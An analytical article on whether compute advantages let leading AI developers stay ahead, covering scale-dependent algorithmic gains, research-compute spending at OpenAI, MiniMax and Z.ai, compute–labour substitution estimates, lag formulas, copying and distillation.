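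Their figure for the Transformer is lower than the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, though it comes from translation tests against various older designs. Ho and colleagues estimated only 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula treats the Transformer's gain as nearly fixed, so any benefit that grew with budgets would probably show up as general progress over time.

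Sanderson and colleagues also ran tests on a scaled-down version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured how many steps it needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Class | Gain at ~50M parameters | Gain at ~110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
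| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

At the larger size, the compute-dependent methods went from harmful to nearly neutral, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. A small laboratory that tested them only on small models might have given up on them. But neither method produced a gain in these tests, so evidence that they help at large scale has to come from elsewhere. The numbers at the larger size are a little odd, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given it a gain of at least 1 under the team's own definition.

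The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, although these methods are supposed to help equally at every scale. At least over this narrow range, that makes them more useful to small developers than to large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on the project, takes the 3.5-fold gain as a sign that meaningful progress can continue on fixed hardware. He also calls such gains "small peanuts" next to those of the compute-dependent methods, and the contrast is greater for the larger model.

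Josephson uses DeepSeek as his example of a constrained developer. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, against 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He notes that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used were compute-dependent. DeepSeek could benefit from them because its training run, though much smaller than Meta's, was still many millions of times larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

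### How far the curves can stretch

The argument's main weakness is that its conclusions extend far beyond the scale of its experiments. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the Transformer experiments at about 10¹⁸, while the reconstruction extends to about 10²³. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and adds that the project was short of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments over three days on eight GPUs.

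Over that distance, a small error in the exponents changes the total gain a lot. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, but its low end is about a seventh of Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate of 3,360×. An earlier fit by the same team gave 6,930×. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every version, so that finding is more reliable than any particular multiple.

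The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Something similar happened with optimisers. Researchers long thought that an older optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers, until some of them found settings that nearly closed the gap.

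Other omissions may have made the estimated scale-dependent share of progress too low. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture of experts with a constant gain of at most two times, a figure they took from other papers and did not test. Forethought cites two more recent papers in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates a gain of seven times at 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates conflict, but if either is right, the scale-dependent share is larger than 88%.

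### Data and reinforcement learning

Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues tested better training data, which may matter more than any of the refinements they removed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, directly compares the gains from data and model recipes. The researchers took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and harder tests might have favored other kinds of data.

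It is unclear whether better data favours small developers or large ones. The researchers suspect careful selection helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering is best. If so, some of the 12-fold gain would disappear in the largest training runs. On the other hand, the researchers think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their experiment couldn't measure that benefit, which only helps developers with large clusters.

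Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap in the evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text), but they did not study it. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from rewards, and small models seldom do. Beren Millidge similarly argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward without such training.

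Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and Forethought describes its evidence as suggestive at most. Even if the gain depends on scale, a small developer might not have to pay for that scale, because it could download a strong open-weight model and apply reinforcement learning to it instead of pretraining its own. This would not have worked with the Transformer in 2017, when the benefit depended on how much compute a developer could put into its own training run.

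## What it costs in compute to find a better algorithm

A small developer that starts from someone else's open-weight model saves the compute needed to train it, as well as the compute its makers used to find out how to train it, which may have been much more. If good methods take a lot of compute to find, part of any lead in algorithms comes from an earlier lead in chips. A laboratory with excellent researchers but few chips would then struggle to find the next method, even if it had learned all the existing ones.

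### What experiments are for

Theory is not much help in predicting whether a change to a model will improve it, so researchers train one model with the change and one without, on the same data, and compare the results. With small models, this takes little compute.

Small tests can mislead, though, because some gains and some failures appear only in large runs. Developers therefore do test runs at nearly full size, often called derisking runs, before they commit to a final training run.

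The largest tests can easily use more compute than all the earlier ones combined. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, each with a thousandth of the compute of its next final training run, then the best 20 with a fiftieth each, then the best four with a quarter each. The tests use 0.1 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.5 times as much compute as the final run, and the four largest account for two-thirds of that. If the laboratory could trust its results at a fiftieth of full size, it could skip the largest tests and use a third as much compute on testing.

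In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said compute for experiments would probably hold back progress even if research labour were abundant, because experiments would still take time to run. But they thought better-designed experiments and smaller runs could produce many more insights from the same chips. Another option was to work on improvements that need no large experiments, such as scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools and work through long tasks.

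### What three companies spent

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-known case. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total for research and development to $5 billion.

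Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. Most of that cost was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges for that run were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million. All the final runs together came to roughly $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

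The guess about amortisation has little effect on the estimate. Final runs would be 12% of the total if OpenAI had not spread the research cost over time, and 8% with a three-year schedule. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, final runs would be only about a quarter of the total. The leaked figures are a bigger worry, since they include projections for the last three months of 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses, and found it plausible.

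The estimate also covered only one company in one year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research and development compute. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the number of operations in each final run and convert it into dollars:

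cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, needs 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $2.2 million. For pretraining, Denain and Wu allowed for utilisation of about 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They counted models released up to a quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it.

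| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations.

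MiniMax's higher share for final runs is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. The total may also cover a shorter period. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost the same amount as Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the shorter period is right, the full-year cost was larger and MiniMax's share for final runs was smaller.

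Denain and Wu expected followers to spend relatively less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because the share it spends on experiments is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, since it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

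The table does show that comparing only finished models understates the spending gap. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs and about 41 times as much on the rest of research and development. Compared with Z.ai, it spent about 18 times as much on final runs and about 24 times as much on the rest.

Denain and Wu hoped that stock market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more cases. Anthropic has since filed, but it describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split they needed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. That is about 42 times MiniMax's bill for a whole year.

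### What the published methods cost

In published research, new methods appear to take much less compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

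| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not known |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not known |

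Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Several of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check that it still worked. They still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO's developers, for example, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

For the other innovations, the number of operations grew 2.53 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.3 times a year, so the cost of the experiments in these papers nearly doubled each year. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to need about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than it took to train the leading models of 2025.

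He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have found under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

The eight-chip result needs some care because Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including many of those that used the most compute. His operation counts help to fill the gap. Nine of the 13 used more than 6 × 10²² operations each, which would take eight H100s about nine months or longer at 35% utilisation. The other four would take six weeks at most. Adding these to the 14 innovations whose known hardware falls within the limit gives 18 of 36, so half is still about right.

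The 36 papers together used roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used. At the 2025 prices in the earlier example, that compute would cost a little over $3 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute, excluding final training runs.

Much of this gap comes from what Barnett could not count. Papers usually report the experiments that worked and leave out the failures and early attempts. Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each method, not the earlier research it built on. He also left out later work, which other teams may do, to prove that a method works at full scale, and that often takes much more compute. His list excludes methods that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret, and it covers only pretraining, so it misses the reinforcement learning behind reasoning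 models.

His figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute that researchers used. Researchers could have needed less than these figures, because a team with few chips could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett thinks scarcity might also lead researchers to look for different methods that take less compute to find.

Not all of OpenAI's $4.5 billion went on finding better algorithms, either, because some of it paid for synthetic data and for models that the company never released. Without a further breakdown, neither number gives the cost of a typical discovery. Published work shows that a small team can invent something that the largest developers later adopt, as the Transformer's designers did with eight chips. But there is much less published evidence on whether such a team could have confirmed that the Transformer was worth using at the scale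 of GPT-4.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory short of chips might make up for it by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate for AI research. People in the debate had been using one from studies of manufacturing plants.

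Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from AI companies' own choices. (Wu also co-wrote the study of MiniMax and Z.ai.) They start with a research production function, a formula that turns compute and labour into better algorithms:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and θ is a constant. F is research effort, which depends on research compute K and research labour L. The exponent φ says whether proportional improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better (φ below 1) or easier (φ above 1). The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Research effort is

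F = (γ × K^p + (1 − γ) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, and a laboratory increases its number of researchers tenfold without buying any chips. If σ is 2.58, then p is 0.612. The average of 10^0.612 (about 4.1) and 1 is 2.55, and 2.55^(1/0.612) is about 4.6, so research effort rises to about 4.6 times its original level. If σ is 1, it rises to the square root of ten, or about 3.2, times its original level. If σ is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so the new ones add nothing.

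| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× the researchers | Effort with 100× the researchers | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply to a laboratory that buys ten times as many research chips and hires nobody. A high elasticity therefore gives a chip-rich laboratory a large advantage even if its staff is ordinary, but it also lets a chip-poor laboratory compete if it has many good researchers. With a low elasticity, extra chips or researchers are wasted unless the laboratory has enough of the other.

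Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in runaway progress, in which better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers, who then find still better algorithms. They asked whether this could happen with a fixed stock of chips. Their condition depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, progress runs away when φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it runs away when φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1.
- If σ is below 1, it runs away only when φ > 1.

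If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sum is 1.2 when σ is above 1, so progress runs away. The sum is 0.8 when σ is exactly 1, and only the 0.4 counts when σ is below 1, so progress doesn't run away in either case. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per employee. For a company that minimises its costs, the model gives

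ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 firm-years, although the ranges of years they list for the four companies add up to 25. In this raw-compute version, σ comes out at 2.58. A 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with about 28% more compute per employee, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

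The raw-compute version ignores the growing size of the best models. Researchers who want to know whether a method works on this year's largest model need larger experiments than they did three years ago. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a frontier-experiments version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best model:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

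The multiplier x accounts for what a company can learn from smaller tests. If it can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments nearly perfect complements.

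The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If compute halves in price and the best model needs four times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much. Over the whole period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the raw-compute version, that share grew as compute got cheaper, as it would if compute could replace staff. In the frontier-experiments version, it grew as experiments got more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

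In the frontier-experiments version, more research compute may not help a company keep its lead. A laboratory with ten times its rival's research compute can run ten times as many experiments at the same model size, but if its best model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more frontier experiments than the rival. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that a million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But OpenAI used only about half of its compute that year for research and development, and it now has to test methods for models well beyond GPT-4's scale.

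Whitfill and Wu checked both versions by changing the sample or the method.

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

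Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the frontier-experiments version, whose estimate of σ never gets far above zero. The raw-compute version is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements, though the estimate is not significantly different from 1. At 0.89, ten times the researchers would still produce 2.9 times the research effort, close to the 3.2 at σ = 1. But the condition for runaway progress would become φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

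They don't choose between the versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, and doing so changes it completely.

The other data are also rough. The employee counts come from the company database PitchBook and include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers make up a constant share of employees, but OpenAI's share probably changed after ChatGPT. They took DeepMind's wages up to 2023 and OpenAI's up to 2018 from financial statements, and the rest from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor.

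### The constant one-third

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of training compute for every company and every year. They took training compute from Epoch AI's database of models, and the ratio from a report that OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending. They call this their coarsest variable.

Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that the assumed one-to-three ratio of research to training compute is far too low. The ratio matches the leaked figures of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training, but the final runs of released models, which are mostly what the database records, cost only about $500 million. OpenAI's other research and development compute was about nine times as large as the compute for those runs. By the same comparison, the assumed ratio is too low by a factor of roughly 28 for OpenAI,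 21 for Z.ai and 10 for MiniMax, or somewhat less if experiments use chips less efficiently.

This error alone doesn't affect the estimates of σ, because multiplying every company's research compute by 28 changes only the constant in the equation. It also doesn't matter if the ratio differs between companies, because Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own constant. A ratio that changed over time could affect the estimates, but Epoch AI's figures cannot show whether it did, since they cover each company for only one period.

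If the true ratio of research to training compute tripled each time wages rose tenfold relative to compute prices, both estimates would rise by log 3 / log 10, or 0.48, to about 3.06 and 0.37. The frontier-experiments estimate would exceed 1 only if the ratio grew almost thirteenfold for each tenfold rise in relative wages. Moderate drift in this ratio would therefore leave researchers and frontier experiments as complements, if the rest of the model is right.

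That version has a more basic problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company ran the same number of frontier experiments in every year, apart from the multiplier x. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which, after cancelling, relates only staff numbers, relative prices and training compute. The −0.10 then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies with higher relative wages didn't employ noticeably fewer people. One would expect this if staff and experiments were complements, but the calculation includes no independent data on how many experiments anyone ran.

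*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly assumes that experiment compute and training compute grow at similar rates, and that experiment compute is the only source of better algorithms. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI time horizons. Adding researchers as a second input, with an elasticity of 1, reduces the slowdown only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

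More recent economic models do not settle whether experiment compute becomes a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) both cite Whitfill and Wu for the possibility, but the second paper leaves experiment compute out of its own model.

A laboratory could test the question directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they find. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomised compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials themselves. The results would still depend on the size of the models the teams worked on. A trial with small models could show that clever researchers get by with very few chips, without showing whether the same is true for models near the size of the best ones.

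## Whether cheaper training helps followers or leaders

A developer that can't afford the leader's chips can wait, because training a model to any given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2021 it cost $5. Followers can therefore soon afford to train models that only the leader could afford before. But the leader pays the same lower prices, so its larger budget also buys more training than it used to.

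### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave these two results separate names. They start from a simple relation between money and performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into the trained model's performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better methods improve f_a. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year.

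A hypothetical example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose training gets four times cheaper each year, and a new capability needs a training run that would cost $400 million today. A developer that always spends $100 million can afford the run in one year. One that spends $10 million needs a fortyfold fall in cost, which takes 2.7 years, and a small team with $100,000 needs six years. By then, the developer spending $100 million can train a model that would cost about $400 billion today.

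Pilz and colleagues conclude that older capabilities spread while the largest investors keep finding new ones first, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Heim and Pilz call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. During this period, governments and developers can still prepare for the capability's spread.

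The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from better hardware and methods, and each can use only AI models it trained itself. In practice, the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods private, which widens their lead. But a leader that publishes its model's parameters lets everyone else use that model without paying to train their own.

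A leader could also respond to cheaper training by spending less, which would help followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that this is unlikely, but the outcome depends on how easily AI can replace other goods. If AI replaces them easily, companies will shift more of their spending to it as it gets cheaper.

### From a compute gap to a time lag

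The two effects say who gets a capability first, but not by how much. Suppose the leader has G times as much compute as the follower, both have equally good methods, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year. If the leader's effective compute is E today, the follower's is E/G, and after t years it will be (E/G) × g^t. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t = G, so

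lag in years = ln(G) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, g = 15. Both rates are close to past ones, but neither has to continue. If nobody's compute grew and only methods improved, g would be 3.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2.5-fold gap | 5-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15× (compute and methods) | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months | 15 months |
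| 3× (methods only) | 10 months | 18 months | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

A tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of ten months in the first case and more than two years in the second. A slowdown in the growth of compute would therefore lengthen the lead, even if the leader never bought another chip. The lead could be longer still, because methods might also improve more slowly without new chips for experiments. Taken literally, the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips might never reach the leader's present level.

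The 30-fold column also applies to a leader that has ten times as many chips as the follower and methods three times as efficient. If the leader kept those methods secret, they would add about five months to its lead at the faster rate of growth, or a year at the slower one.

The formula can also convert a lag into a gap. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which at g = 15 corresponds to a gap of 15^(4/12), or about 2.5 times. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, which corresponds to a gap of about five times. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, expect a fivefold American advantage to produce a shorter lag of three to six months. They note that both countries divide their chips among many companies, so the ratio between the countries can differ a lot from the ratio between their best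 laboratories.

DeepSeek-R1 also came out sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. A tenfold gap should have meant a ten-month lag, but R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it, and that R1 was close to o1 only on some benchmarks.

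### Inventing faster and copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To shrink a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, the followers would need to get about four times as much out of each chip as the leaders do. Improvements that help both sides equally leave the gap unchanged, so Epoch AI looked for advantages that only the poorer laboratories would have.

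Poorer laboratories might invent better methods. They have a strong reason to save compute, and they can take risks that would be very expensive for a company with much larger training runs. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, and an attention mechanism that uses less memory.

But richer laboratories can run more experiments, and some of the best methods help only at large scale. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI says the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a method that came from a rich laboratory,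 like the Transformer, may not have needed much compute to find.

Copying is more promising, and it can be quick even when the inventor gives few details. In 2021 a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much compute to train. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the idea behind o1 within two weeks of its announcement, although Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model for another five months.

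A laboratory that learned a method the day it came out would still have to train a model with it. If training took three months, the leader's effective compute would almost double in that time, assuming it grew 15-fold a year. Richer laboratories can also copy poorer ones, which make this easier when they publish their work. Researchers also move both ways between them.

Copying has a more basic limit. The lag formula already assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, so even perfect copying would leave a follower with a tenth of the chips ten months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader pausing its research, has a similar result. Ideas spread fastest when the gap in capability is wide, so they help the follower most at the beginning. Later the follower has to rely on its own research, and a shortage of compute then slows it down.

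### Distillation

Distillation could give a follower an advantage that the leader doesn't have, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The leader can distil its own large models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't produce a model more capable than its best.

DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The training data contained about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a collection of mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions).

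| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model, with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1, kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. Epoch AI found a similar split in pretraining compute, which distillation appeared to reduce severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer that reported only MATH could make its small model look almost as good as R1. These figures leave out the cost of pretraining the Qwen models, which Alibaba had already paid.

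Broader tests suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The first saving is measured in tokens and the second in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

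Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. If distillation narrowed the gap by a factor of four, the gap would fall to 2.5 and the lag to four months, which matches the observed lag of open-weight models. But a factor of three would give a lag of about five months and a factor of six just over two, so the match is weak evidence that distillation explains the lag. The match also depends on how the observed lag is measured, since the stricter method gives six months.

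Followers can probably collect enough data from a leader's model to improve their own. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training methods, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model in post-training, the stage after it has learned from large amounts of text.

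Distillation has limits as a way to keep up, though. A follower can't start until it has access to the stronger model, and leaders can restrict their best models to selected customers or keep them private. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. Lambert adds that broad reasoning ability usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error in large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to pay for some of this training itself.

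After considering all three routes, Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference. It admits that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the result. It also expects leaders to gain more in the next few years from using their own AI systems for research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

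### Why modest models might converge on the best

All of this assumes that more effective compute keeps producing worthwhile gains. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gains shrink, so cheap models will eventually perform almost as well as expensive ones. It compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training compute with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year.

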